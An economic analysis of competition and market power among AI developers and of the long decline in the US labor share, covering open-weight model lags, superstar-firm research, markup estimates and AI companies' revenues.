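The rival in the example keeps the price at $8 but sells nothing, so it has no revenue to pay for its training. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) mainly examines whether developers in that position will stay in business. It found plenty of competition at the time. OpenAI's GPT-4 had been far ahead of other models in 2023, but by November 2024 sixteen developers had models that beat the original version. OpenAI had cut the price of generating text by 92 percent in under twenty months, and many observers thought the leading companies were barely covering their running costs. Elon Musk's xAI had a model in the top three within 17 months of its founding.

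Korinek and Vipra doubt that this will last, partly because of scale. Training a model is a large fixed cost and running it is cheap, so the company with the most customers has the lowest cost per customer. Spending on compute for the most advanced models had been growing about threefold a year. The most developers a market can support is its total margin divided by what each developer must spend to keep up. If employers' ten billion tasks yield a margin of $30 billion and keeping up costs $10 billion a year, the market can support at most three developers. If keeping up costs $30 billion, it can support only one. The market is growing too, and Korinek and Vipra leave open whether it or the cost of training will grow faster. A small developer can't easily avoid this competition by specializing, because the same general model writes code, plans holidays and gives health advice.

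Online platforms went through something similar in the 2000s. Many companies entered and lost money for years, until only one or a few remained and could charge what they liked. Social networks were especially prone to this because each new member made the network more useful to the others. Korinek and Vipra think this effect matters much less for AI, because one person's use of ChatGPT doesn't directly help other users.

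AI development has a feedback loop that platforms never had. AI systems help to program their successors, so a developer with better internal models can build the next one faster and pull further ahead. In the extreme case, a model that improves itself without human help leaves every competitor behind, and its owner has a monopoly on the tasks that only it can do. In the example, the rival would never arrive and the price would stay near $100.

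Customers may also find it hard to leave. Marciniak (2026) points out in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that a company that has adapted its data, security and staff training to one provider must redo much of that work to switch. If switching costs an employer the equivalent of $4 a task, the leader can charge $12 instead of $8, and its margin rises from $30 billion to $70 billion. As remedies, Korinek and Vipra suggest common technical standards and services that offer several developers' models for one fee.

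The last danger they discuss is vertical integration, where one company owns several stages of production. Google designs its own AI chips, and Microsoft was at the time both OpenAI's largest investor and its exclusive cloud provider. An integrated company can save money because it doesn't pay a supplier's markup, and it may pass some of the savings on to customers. It can also hurt competitors. If the leader in the example owned the data centers that its rival rents and raised the rent until the rival's cost was $12, the leader could charge $12 as well.

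Counting models can therefore overstate competition, because, as Marciniak notes, several models may depend on the same cloud company or chip maker. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, has warned that three companies control two thirds of AI compute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025). Barnett (2026) is less worried, because each big integrated company competes with the others and with specialists at every stage. That is a fair description of developers, but it fits chips less well. Korinek and Vipra cite an early 2024 estimate that Nvidia had 98 percent of the market for data center graphics chips.

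### Why followers could keep up

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib reject the idea that AI tends toward monopoly. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two. Legal scholars such as Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* that AI has this property because training a model is expensive but answering each question is cheap.

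Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that the cost of training matters only relative to the size of the market. They cite a guess that GPT-5 cost about $1 billion to train, when OpenAI was expecting more than $13 billion in revenue in 2025 and spending perhaps $5 billion on running its models. That comparison somewhat understates the industry's costs, because a developer has to train a replacement within months and pay for the research behind it. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the leading companies lose money, which they attribute to spending on research and growth.

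Their better argument is that following is cheap. GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which was much better, for a little over $5 million and published it in late 2024. Critics object that the $5 million leaves out the research that made such a cheap run possible. Goldstein and Salib answer that the research is now done, so others can repeat the result at about that price. They see two reasons why this will continue:

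- The training cost of a given level of ability halves about every eight months. If the cost of laying track had fallen like that in the nineteenth century, they write, the railroads would not have been much of a monopoly.
- Ability rises slowly with compute, so each further improvement takes many times more of it. A company that spends a tenth as much as the leader gets a model that is only somewhat worse.

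Goldstein and Salib also doubt that having many users gives a developer a lasting advantage. Developers now improve their models mainly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This depends more on well-designed problems than on records of what customers typed.

Prices have fallen. In 2025 OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) for its o3 model and then $1.25 for GPT-5, which was more capable.

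Because people like different things about ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, Goldstein and Salib expect them to keep paying for more than one. This helps to explain why there will be several developers, but not why prices will be low, since a customer who strongly prefers Claude will pay more for it. Several developers could then survive and each keep a good part of what its own customers save by using AI.

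To show what a competitive industry might look like, they imagine a world economy of $672 trillion in 2045. Four AI companies have automated about 6 percent of it and take in $10 trillion each. Competition holds their profit to 1 percent, like a grocery chain's, so each earns $100 billion. Their combined profit is 0.06 percent of the world's income, and wealth may be more equal than today. They still describe these companies as immensely powerful, and they accept that a chip maker or another supplier with market power could take the gains instead. If they are right about power, low profits would not rule out a concentration of political power, because $10 trillion of the world's spending would still pass through each company.

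### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models hold prices down better than any other kind of competitor, because nobody can take them off the market. A company that earns nothing at $8 may close, but any cloud company can still run a published model for little more than the cost of compute.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the date each open-weight model was released with the first date on which a publicly available proprietary model had reached the same score on an index of AI ability. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, so Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights became public a month earlier.

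The delays in Raschka's earlier cases were 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3. They aren't getting steadily longer, as we would expect if AI that helps build AI were already increasing the leaders' advantage over everyone else. But the comparison covers only publicly available models, and Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

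Most other estimates of the lag are somewhat longer. The research group Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. Scores on public tests may overstate how capable open-weight models are. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones.

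#### What gap would hold prices down

A lag matters most if employers adopt AI quickly. Suppose one developer can do the $100 task and charges almost $100 until an open-weight model catches up, and employers switch to AI at an even pace over five years. If the lag is three months, AI does an average of 2.5 percent of the tasks during that time, and the developer collects about $6 billion at the high price. It collects $25 billion if the lag is six months, $100 billion if it is a year and $400 billion if it is two years. Doubling the lag quadruples this revenue because the high price lasts twice as long and, on average, twice as many tasks have moved to AI.

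On these numbers, a gap of three to six months keeps most of the money away from developers, but a two-year gap doesn't. Employers who expect the price to collapse within months also have reason to wait or to refuse a long contract. But if they all switched on the first day, even a three-month lead would be worth $250 billion. Developers can also earn the high price again each time a new model can do work that no earlier one could. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes open models as permanently catching up for this reason, though costs fall dramatically once an open model can do a given task.

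A developer can charge much more for a system that makes slightly fewer errors. Suppose an open-weight model uses $5 of compute but fails one time in ten, and the employer then pays a person $100 to redo the task. The task costs $15 on average, so a developer whose system never fails can charge nearly $15 and make $100 billion a year. If the open-weight model fails only one time in a hundred, the developer makes $10 billion. But when a mistake in a contract or a tax return costs $5,000, even one failure in a hundred adds an average of $50 per task to the cost of using the open-weight model.

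Buyers seem to pay extra for small differences. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the best open models were two or three points behind the leading closed ones on a widely used index in September, at 30 to 60 percent of the price. Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, estimates that either kind is good enough for tasks that would take a person less than eight hours. If buyers fully agreed, sellers could hardly charge two or three times as much for closed models on that work. Open models hold prices down, but by less than the simple example suggests.

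The supply of open-weight models also depends on companies having a reason to give them away. Korinek and Vipra write that Meta could give away its Llama models because it earns its money from advertising, and that its models were not good enough to sell when it started. These motives can change, and governments can intervene. Mozilla notes that Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 before deciding against it.

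### Selling finished work

All of this assumes that developers sell access to a model and that employers use it to do the work. A developer could instead sell the work itself, for example by offering finished accounts directly to the bookkeeping firm's clients.

A developer that sells access to its model charges roughly the same price per token for a joke as for a merger agreement. If it sells finished work, it can base its price for the agreement on what a lawyer would have cost. If it charges $60 for the $100 task, the client saves $40, the developer makes $55 after compute, and the employer that used to buy access and sell the work to the client gets nothing. On ten billion tasks, the developer's margin would be $550 billion, compared with $30 billion from selling access.

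But another firm could buy access to the rival system for $8 and sell the same finished work for $20. The price of $60 lasts only if something keeps such firms out. The developer might reserve its best model for its own services, or it might already control the office software its clients use. Google and Microsoft have both built AI into their office software. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To Unleash AI Innovation, Stop Model Providers from Picking the Winners*, argue that control of the underlying infrastructure will decide whether a few large companies or independent entrepreneurs build the applications. Public utility rules offer one remedy. American law forbids electricity companies to charge similar customers unreasonably different prices, and Korinek and Vipra suggest that a similar rule could give everyone access to AI models on equal terms.

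A developer that sells finished work also takes on the employer's problems, such as liability for mistakes, licensing and customers who change their minds. Some developers may prefer to leave those to others.

### After a bust

The economists who expect a crash think it would destroy much of the wealth that AI has created on paper. But Wheeler (2026), drawing on the history of railroads in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a bust could let the dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

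In the $100 task, if the rival with a cost of $8 goes bankrupt and the next best system needs $20 of compute, the leader can raise its price to almost $20. Its margin then rises from $30 billion to $150 billion with no improvement in its product. Large companies are also more likely to survive a crash. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that Amazon, Microsoft and Google can absorb losses on AI for a while because they earn money from the demand for cloud services that AI creates. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* adds that this boom may spread its benefits less widely than past booms did, because the owners of AI infrastructure are better placed to charge for its use.

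A bust would also help competition in some ways. Bankrupt companies would sell data centers cheaply, which would lower costs for newcomers as well as for the survivors. Open-weight models would remain available after the companies that made them had failed, and Princeton CITP suggests that they could be the useful leftover of this boom. They would keep prices low for the tasks they can already do. But if nobody could afford to train new ones, they would fall further and further behind, and the survivors would have no rival on tasks that only their newer models could do.

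## What statistics show about large firms and the labor share

The American labor share was falling long before employers could buy AI systems. In the nonfarm business sector, it stayed at roughly 60 to 65 percent from the Second World War until early this century, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). It fell from 63.9 percent at the start of 2000 to 53.7 percent at the start of 2026, according to Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026). By the third quarter of 2026, it had fallen to a record low of 52.7 percent.

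One explanation for the decline in the labor share is that sales have moved to a few highly productive companies in each industry, known as superstar firms, which pay out a small part of their value added as wages. Economists disagree about how much of the decline this explains. The worry about AI developers is similar in that technology helps a few companies grow while workers get less of the income, but AI developers differ from past superstar firms in some important ways.

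### Why large firms pay out a smaller share

Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, derive a firm's labor share from its hiring. Suppose a firm has L workers who each earn w, and it sells Y units at price P. To keep things simple, it buys nothing from other firms, so its value added is PY. If 1 percent more labor raises output by α percent, one more worker adds αY/L units, and each extra unit costs wL/(αY) in wages. Call that cost c. The wage bill wL is then αcY, and dividing it by PY gives

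labor share = α × c/P = α/m

where m is the markup, the ratio of the price to the cost of producing one more unit. If α is 0.75, a firm that sells at cost pays 75 percent of its value added to workers. A firm with the same technology and wages but a markup of 1.25 pays out 60 percent. Productive firms tend to have higher markups because they can stay cheaper than their rivals without passing on all of their savings.

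Overhead is another reason large firms have lower labor shares. Head office staff and programmers cost about the same however much the firm sells, so their pay adds a second term to the formula, overhead pay divided by value added. An overhead payroll of $1 million adds 10 percentage points to the labor share of a firm with value added of $10 million, but only 0.1 points if value added is $1 billion. Large firms can therefore have lower labor shares even if every firm charges the same markup. Some technology also works like overhead. Walmart invested in computer systems to track its supplies and stock, which a smaller chain could hardly have afforded.

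An industry's labor share is an average of its firms' labor shares, weighted by value added, so it can fall even if no firm's share changes. Suppose large firms pay workers 40 percent of value added and small firms pay them 70 percent. If the large firms grow from 20 to 50 percent of the industry's value added, its labor share falls from 64 to 55 percent.

In the paper's model, stronger competition can cause such a shift. When customers can compare prices more easily, every firm cuts its markup, which raises the labor share at each firm. But customers also move to the cheapest producers, whose labor shares are lowest. If productivity among firms follows a Pareto distribution, the long-tailed curve that economists usually assume, the two effects cancel exactly. The overall labor share falls only if productivity is more unequal than a Pareto distribution implies. Nobody can observe the productivity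 distribution directly, so economists need data to determine which effect is larger.

### Thirty years of census records

Autor and colleagues used the Economic Census, in which the US Census Bureau surveys every workplace in selected sectors every five years. Their data cover manufacturing, retail, wholesale and services from 1982 to 2012, and finance, utilities and transportation from 1992 to 2012. These sectors account for about 80 percent of American employment and output. The census gives each workplace's payroll, sales, number of employees and parent company. It gives value added only for manufacturing, so in the other sectors the researchers measured the labor share as payroll divided by sales.

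Sales became more concentrated within 676 narrowly defined industries. The four largest firms' share of an industry's sales rose by an average of 1.0 percentage point every five years in manufacturing and 2.3 points in retail, or about 6 and 14 points over thirty years. Their share of employment rose less, so they did not add workers in proportion to their sales.

The labor share fell most in the industries that became most concentrated. In manufacturing, a 10-percentage-point rise in the four largest firms' share of an industry's sales was associated with a fall of about 1.5 points in its labor share. The same pattern appeared in all six sectors studied, and it was almost twice as strong in high-tech industries.

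The pattern is consistent, but it explains little of the decline in manufacturing's labor share. The market share of the four largest firms rose by 1.0 point every five years, which is associated with a fall of about 0.15 points in the labor share. The actual fall averaged 2.2 points, so rising concentration directly accounts for less than a tenth of it.

Sales can also move toward firms with low labor shares without making the top four bigger. To measure this, Autor and colleagues split the change in each sector's labor share into four parts. The first is the change at the average surviving firm, counting every firm equally. The second is the shift of sales among surviving firms toward those with low labor shares. The third and fourth come from firms that closed and firms that opened. The table gives the results in percentage points.

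| Sector and measure | Average surviving firm | Shift between surviving firms | Closures | New firms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing, payroll over value added, 1982–2012 | −2.9 | −13.2 | −5.1 | +5.2 | −16.1 |
| Manufacturing, payroll over sales, 1982–2012 | −1.7 | −4.5 | −4.9 | +4.5 | −6.7 |
| Retail, payroll over sales, 1982–2012 | +4.4 | −5.4 | −1.1 | +1.3 | −0.9 |
| Wholesale, payroll over sales, 1982–2012 | +4.7 | −4.6 | −2.0 | +1.8 | −0.1 |
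| Services, payroll over sales, 1982–2012 | +1.7 | −0.8 | +1.6 | −2.3 | +0.2 |
| Utilities and transportation, payroll over sales, 1992–2012 | +0.4 | −3.3 | +0.4 | +0.7 | −1.8 |
| Finance, payroll over sales, 1992–2012 | +4.9 | −0.8 | −2.9 | +2.0 | +3.3 |

The shift of activity between surviving firms lowered the labor share in every sector. In manufacturing, it accounts for about four fifths of the fall in payroll relative to value added, and for practically all of the fall when benefits such as health insurance are counted as pay.

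Outside manufacturing, payroll hardly changed relative to sales in retail, wholesale and services, and it rose in finance. National accounts, which measure value added in every sector, do show that workers' share fell in all the nonfinancial sectors over those thirty years. But the census evidence for a large fall comes mostly from manufacturing.

The table's average for surviving firms gives a workshop with five employees the same weight as a car maker. Using older methods that give large firms more weight, Autor and colleagues found that declines within firms mattered more and came mainly from the larger firms. So the typical firm's labor share changed little, but the labor share fell at many big firms.

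#### Winners that change

In *The Micro-Level Anatomy of the Labor Share Decline* (2021), Kehrig and Vincent found that American manufacturing paid 61 percent of its value added to workers in 1967 and 41 percent in 2012, while the typical factory's labor share rose by more than 3 points. That agrees with the census results. But they also found that the factories responsible for the overall decline had labor shares that fell as they grew, rather than starting out as superstars. A factory that doubles its value added from $10 million to $20 million while its payroll goes from $6 million to $7 million cuts its labor share from 60 to 35 percent. Autor and colleagues' shift between firms includes this kind of change, so both studies can be right.

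Kehrig and Vincent also found that factories with low labor shares paid ordinary wages but brought in much more revenue per worker, partly because they charged higher prices than similar factories. In the superstar model, by contrast, winners charge lower prices. Their result suggests that some winners simply had a popular product. The advantage was also temporary, as these factories' labor shares recovered after five to eight years.

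That makes past superstar firms a weak precedent for lasting political power, although a large company can own many factories and replace one success with another. Autor and colleagues found that the largest firm in an industry operated in 13 other industries on average in 1982, but in fewer than 9 by 2012. By then, a firm among the top four in one industry was among the top four in only 0.24 others on average. There were also many of these firms, since more than two thousand companies must have held the top-four positions across 676 industries. The fall in the labor share between 1982 and 2012 therefore does not show that income moved to a handful of owners.

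### How much markups have risen

If superstar firms charge higher markups, the average markup should have risen as they grew. De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, estimated markups from the accounts of publicly traded companies. They divided each company's sales by the direct cost of what it sold, then multiplied the result by an estimate of how much output rises with that spending. They estimated that the average American company charged 21 percent above marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) in 1980 and 61 percent in 2016. The median markup didn't change, so the increase came from rising markups at the top of the distribution and from sales moving to companies with high markups. The paper also reports that the average profit rate rose from 1 to 8 percent.

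Under the formula α/m, a rise in the markup from 1.21 to 1.61 would cut labor's share by a quarter if nothing else changed. A labor share of 64 percent would fall to 48 percent, well below even the record low of 2026. Overhead could explain part of the gap between this result and the actual labor share, because a markup over marginal cost also has to pay for research, advertising and management, and much of that money goes to wages.

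The estimate may be too high. In a comment published under the same title, Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026) found that the computer code behind it dropped 27 percent of the observations, which the article didn't mention. Most were dropped because a company had not listed its selling and administrative expenses separately. Ford, Delta Airlines and UPS, among others, have not always done so. The formula for markups doesn't need this item, and the dropped companies tended to have lower markups.

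With those companies included, the average markup still reaches a similar level by 2016, but almost all of the increase comes from finance and insurance. Benkard and colleagues attribute much of that to bookkeeping, because the database counts a lender's interest income as sales but usually leaves its interest payments out of costs. Measured this way, the markup of Fannie Mae, the government-backed mortgage company, rose from 267 percent in 2011 to 2,130 percent in 2016. Without finance and insurance, the average markup rose only from a little under 1.30 in the mid-1980s to about 1.35 by 2016, which would cut a labor share of 64 percent by about 2.4 points.

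De Loecker and his coauthors replied that unusual pharmaceutical firms caused the different result. Benkard and colleagues then removed every pharmaceutical firm and got almost the same answer as before. The critics have the better case, at least for listed companies, but manufacturing may be different. Autor and colleagues estimated from census records that the average manufacturing markup, weighted toward larger firms, rose from about 1.2 in 1982 to 1.8 in 2012 by one method, while the median stayed flat or fell.

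Both sides agree that sales moved toward companies with high markups. De Loecker and Eeckhout still give this shift a large role in *The Macroeconomics of Market Power*, a later review. But Benkard and colleagues found that markups within existing companies fell on average, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that weak competition law has let companies raise prices freely.

Concentration figures have drawn similar criticism. ITIF's *The Myth of Declining Competition* (2026) cites economists Carl Shapiro and Ali Yurukoglu, the latter also a critic of the markup estimates, who point out that studies of narrowly defined markets find lower or falling concentration. When a national chain opens next to an independent hardware store, for example, national concentration rises but local shoppers have more choice. ITIF also reports that concentration looks much lower once imports are counted.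 But Autor and colleagues had already allowed for imports in manufacturing and found that the link between concentration and the labor share barely weakened.

### Has the labor share really fallen?

Some economists think much of the measured decline in the labor share comes from how statisticians decide what counts as income and who earns it. The bookkeeping firm, with value added of $800,000 and a wage bill of $600,000, illustrates the main disputes.

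- **Intellectual property.** Suppose $50,000 of the firm's purchases is custom software. If statisticians treat it as an investment, like a building, instead of an ordinary expense, value added rises to $850,000 and the labor share drops from 75 to 71 percent, although nobody's pay has changed. Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng argue that the American labor share would have fallen little if statisticians had kept treating such spending as an expense.
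- **Owners' income.** An owner who does $60,000 worth of bookkeeping a year can take the money as salary or as profit. Switching from salary to profit lowers the firm's labor share from 82.5 to 75 percent. Autor and colleagues cite research by Smith and colleagues in which this accounts for only a minority of the decline.
- **Wear and tear.** If the firm's computers lose $50,000 of value a year, the income left after replacing them is $750,000, and workers get 80 percent of it. Computers and software wear out faster than buildings, so as firms buy more of them, the usual measure of the labor share can fall without owners getting any richer.
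- **Self-employment.** A self-employed bookkeeper earns $90,000 from 2,000 hours of work. If the average employee earns $30 an hour, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts $60,000 of this as labor income and the rest as profit, but the true split is a guess.
- **Housing.** National output includes the rent that homeowners would pay if they were tenants in their own homes. When house prices go up, this imaginary rent can rise too, and none of it is wages.

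The housing dispute doesn't affect the record low of 2026, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics leaves households out of its measure. Self-employment doesn't seem to explain the low either, since employees' share of national income, which can be calculated without guessing about the self-employed, has also dropped sharply. Neither problem affects the census, which covers only firms with employees.

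The objection about intellectual property is harder to dismiss. Autor and colleagues answer that a change in how statisticians treat software can't lower the ratio of payroll to sales. That answer works well for manufacturing, where the ratio fell by 6.7 points, but much less well for retail, wholesale and services, where it hardly moved. The dispute will probably matter more as AI spending grows, because most of the cost of training a model is spending on research and software.

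#### Other countries

Autor and colleagues show that the labor share has fallen since the 1970s in ten of twelve rich countries. The other two, Sweden and the United Kingdom, have no clear trend, though one study finds a decline in Britain after correcting for employers' payments into underfunded pension schemes. The national accounts count those payments as current workers' pay. Another study that Autor and colleagues cite found a decline between 1991 and 2014 in 29 large countries that produced about two thirds of world output.

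The trend depends on the period studied, however. In Autor and Kausik's data for eleven rich countries other than the United States, which start in the mid-1990s, the labor share rose slightly. The newest technology was available in all of these countries, so if only the American labor share fell substantially, technology can't fully explain the decline.

### Other explanations for the decline

Imports are one possible explanation for the decline in the labor share, because American firms may have moved their most labor-intensive work abroad. Autor and colleagues found that manufacturing industries with more foreign competition lost jobs, but their labor shares fell no more than those of other industries. Trade also does not easily explain the decline in wholesale, retail and utilities, which face little foreign competition.

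Equipment, especially computers, has also become much cheaper, and Karabarbounis and Neiman attribute the falling labor share to this. As in the task-based formula, cheaper machines lower labor's share only if the elasticity of substitution is above 1. Karabarbounis and Neiman estimate that it is, but most studies put it below 1. Labor's share did fall more in manufacturing industries with more capital, but the link between concentration and falling labor shares was just as strong after Autor and colleagues controlled for that.

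Thomas Piketty emphasizes weaker unions and lower minimum wages to explain the fall in the labor share. Autor and colleagues doubt this explanation because the labor share fell in countries with strong unions as well as weak ones. If the labor share has been stable outside the United States since the 1990s, their objection is much weaker.

Weak enforcement of competition law would also produce large firms with high profits. Autor and colleagues think it is unlikely to be the main cause, because concentration also rose in Europe, where the authorities have been stricter. They also found faster growth in patents and productivity in industries that became more concentrated. These correlations are weak, between about 0.06 and 0.13 in manufacturing, so large firms in some industries may still have grown by keeping competitors out.

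Technology may also have spread more slowly from leading firms to the rest. A study of 24 rich countries found that the productivity gap between these two groups widened from 2001 to 2013. Autor and colleagues found that concentration rose more, and the labor share fell more, in industries where later patents had become slower to cite new ones. AI might speed up or slow down the spread of technology. Open-weight models give small firms nearly the same tools as large ones within months, but a firm still needs good data and skilled staff to use them.

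### The record low of 2026

The labor share fell by one percentage point between the first and third quarters of 2026. Fortune's Roytburg (2026), in *'I don't think there's a floor'*, attributes the productivity gains behind the second-quarter record to a decade of ordinary automation, capital spending, and slower hiring after firms overhired following the pandemic, rather than to AI. Higher oil prices had also raised inflation, and pay had trouble keeping up. Employers' spending on compensation rose by 2.6 percent in the second quarter, which Daco, the EY-Parthenon economist, estimates was flat or slightly negative after inflation. Profit margins reached a record 14.9 percent of national output.

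Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr said in November that AI had displaced relatively few workers so far and had added jobs in some places, according to Reuters. But he also saw signs that it was replacing workers in some sectors, especially younger and less experienced ones.

Long-run productivity figures don't show much of an AI effect either. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour has grown by 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 2.2 percent a year since 1947. The labor share was roughly stable for most of the decades since 1947, so productivity growth at this pace doesn't by itself reduce workers' share of income. The share falls when pay grows more slowly than productivity. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour rose by 2.4 percent and hourly compensation by only 0.7 percent after inflation.

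Figures for the third quarter alone look more like what an AI boom would produce. Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent while hours worked did not grow. Nonfinancial corporations' profit per unit of output was 18.7 percent higher than a year earlier, and their labor cost per unit was 0.8 percent lower. But quarterly figures are volatile and subject to revision. The Bureau first estimated productivity growth for the quarter at 3.6 percent, and productivity last grew this fast in the third quarter of 2020, when generative AI was not the cause.

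Daco expects labor's share to keep falling while the gains go to capital and a limited number of firms, and does not think the decline will stop at 50 percent. The 1990s offer a more hopeful precedent. A handful of companies made the early investments in computing and earned the early profits, but cheaper software then raised productivity across the economy, and wages followed. Census records also show that payroll rose relative to sales in every sector except manufacturing between 1997 and 2002. But the benefits of AI may not spread on the same schedule.

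### Would AI developers have the same effect?

A superstar firm takes sales from other firms in its own industry. A big bookkeeping chain that wins clients from small firms lowers the industry's labor share because it pays workers a smaller share of its income than the small firms do, but it doesn't change the labor share within them. An AI developer sells to bookkeeping firms, law firms and insurers, and it lowers the labor share within those firms by taking over work their employees did.

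AI would therefore affect a different column of the census table from the growth of superstar firms, which shows up as a shift between surviving firms. If every bookkeeping firm bought the same AI system and laid off 40% of its staff, no sales would move between firms, and the fall in the labor share would appear in the column for the average surviving firm. From 1982 to 2012, that column was positive in every sector except manufacturing. A large fall in it across many industries at once, mostly those that use AI heavily, would be new.

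AI could still turn some of its customers into superstar firms. Adapting a system to a company's records and training its staff is an overhead cost, which a large chain can spread over more clients. If the chain then takes over the market, the labor share falls as it has with earlier superstar firms, and much of the money goes to the chain rather than the AI developer.

The customers' accounts are easy to misread. The table compares a $40,000-a-year AI system with a $220,000 one for the bookkeeping firm that replaces four of its ten people and keeps its fees at $1 million.

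| Measure | Before AI | Cheap AI | Expensive AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll over sales | 60% | 36% | 36% |
| Labor share of value added | 75% | 47% | 62% |
| Labor share if statisticians don't subtract the AI fee | 75% | 45% | 45% |

When the developer takes more of the money, the customer firm's labor share is higher, because the fee is subtracted from the firm's value added and counted in the developer's. A researcher who looked only at customer firms would conclude that expensive AI was better for workers, even though the same four people lost their jobs. The ratio of payroll to sales doesn't show who got the money either, since it is 36 percent in both cases.

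The figures in the last row could easily appear in real statistics. For manufacturers, the census subtracts materials, fuel, electricity and contract work from sales, but not most purchased services. Autor and colleagues had to estimate those services from industry data, and the correction more than doubled the strength of the link between concentration and the labor share. An AI subscription is a purchased service. Without a similar correction, the census would count the AI developer's income as its customer's, and both kinds of AI would look the same in the statistics.

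AI companies could also lower the national labor share without replacing anyone, because they earn a lot of money with few employees. In a $31 trillion economy where workers get half, if developers, chip companies and data centers added $300 billion of value added and paid 20 percent of it to workers, the national share would fall by about 0.3 percentage points. Profits would rise, but no existing worker would lose pay.

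To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know what the same firms pay for AI, what they pay their staff and what they charge their customers. If a firm's payroll falls and its AI fees rise by nearly as much, the developer or its suppliers are collecting the savings. If the fees stay small and the firm's profit rises, the firm is keeping the savings. If the firm's prices fall, they are reaching the public. Researchers would also need developers' accounts to see how far AI prices exceed the cost of compute. In Barr's hopeful case, in which AI becomes "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity", developers' markups would be low whatever happened to their customers' payrolls.

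The American government doesn't yet collect all of this in one place. The Economic Census comes closest, but it runs only every five years. The 2022 round was too early to capture much use of generative AI, and the next covers 2027. Analysis can take years longer. Autor and colleagues published their analysis of the 2012 census in 2020, eight years later.

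## What AI developers earn today, and how far that is from a national wage bill

Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue is now a little less than 1 percent of what American employers pay their workers, and the two companies together spend more than they take in. Until October 2026, outsiders knew AI developers' finances mostly from leaks. Then Anthropic published a prospectus, the document an American company must file before it first sells shares to the public. OpenAI is still private, but journalists have obtained parts of its accounts.

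### Run rates

Most published figures for AI revenue are run rates, which project revenue from a recent period, often a month, over a full year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) tracks the run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic for the research group Epoch AI. Their combined run rate was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August. Few companies of that size, if any, have ever grown so fast.

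Anthropic's run-rate revenue reached about $81 billion at the end of October, according to *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026). OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Together they total about $131 billion.

A fast-growing company's run rate is far higher than the money it has collected. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan 2026), and another $17 billion in the third quarter, or about $33 billion in nine months. Companies also calculate their run rates differently. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore 2026) reports that OpenAI adds its income from active subscriptions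 to a projection of how much customers will use its products. OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of September, but its revenue for the quarter was $10 billion, or $40 billion at an annual rate, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Growth during the quarter explains part of the difference.

Anthropic and OpenAI also count sales through cloud providers differently. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a developer's model, and the cloud company keeps $20. A developer using gross accounting records $100 of revenue and a $20 expense, while one using net accounting records only $80 of revenue, so profit is the same under both methods. Anthropic reports gross revenue because it regards itself as the seller, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*, while OpenAI records only its own share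 of some partners' sales.

OpenAI's revenue depends heavily on whether it is counted gross or net. In September, news outlets reported its run rate as $70 billion, a gross figure that OpenAI had given investors so they could compare it with Anthropic. By OpenAI's usual net method it was $50 billion, as Mills (2026) explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. Net accounting would lower Anthropic's revenue by only 6 to 10 percent. The two companies' combined run rate is about $150 billion gross or $125 billion net. The gross figure better measures what customers spend on AI, while the net figure better measures what developers receive.

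You and Bye cite an estimate by the research firm Exponential View that the whole generative AI industry had a revenue run rate of about $175 billion in June, with double counting removed. Other companies that only develop models, such as Mistral and the Chinese developers, each had a run rate below $1 billion when last reported. Google's AI revenue is much harder to measure. Bernstein and Cummings (2026) point out in *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* that companies with other large businesses don't show clearly how much they earn from AI, and that Google can largely pay for its AI laboratory, chips and data centers out of advertising profits.

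### Less than one percent of American pay

The two developers' yearly revenue of $131 billion equals 0.8 percent of the 2025 American wage bill of $15.77 trillion, and the whole industry's revenue equals an estimated 1.1 percent. American pay rose by $720 billion in 2025, more than five times the two companies' yearly revenue. Their revenue from American employers is less than 0.8 percent of the wage bill, because they also sell to foreign companies and to people who use AI at home.

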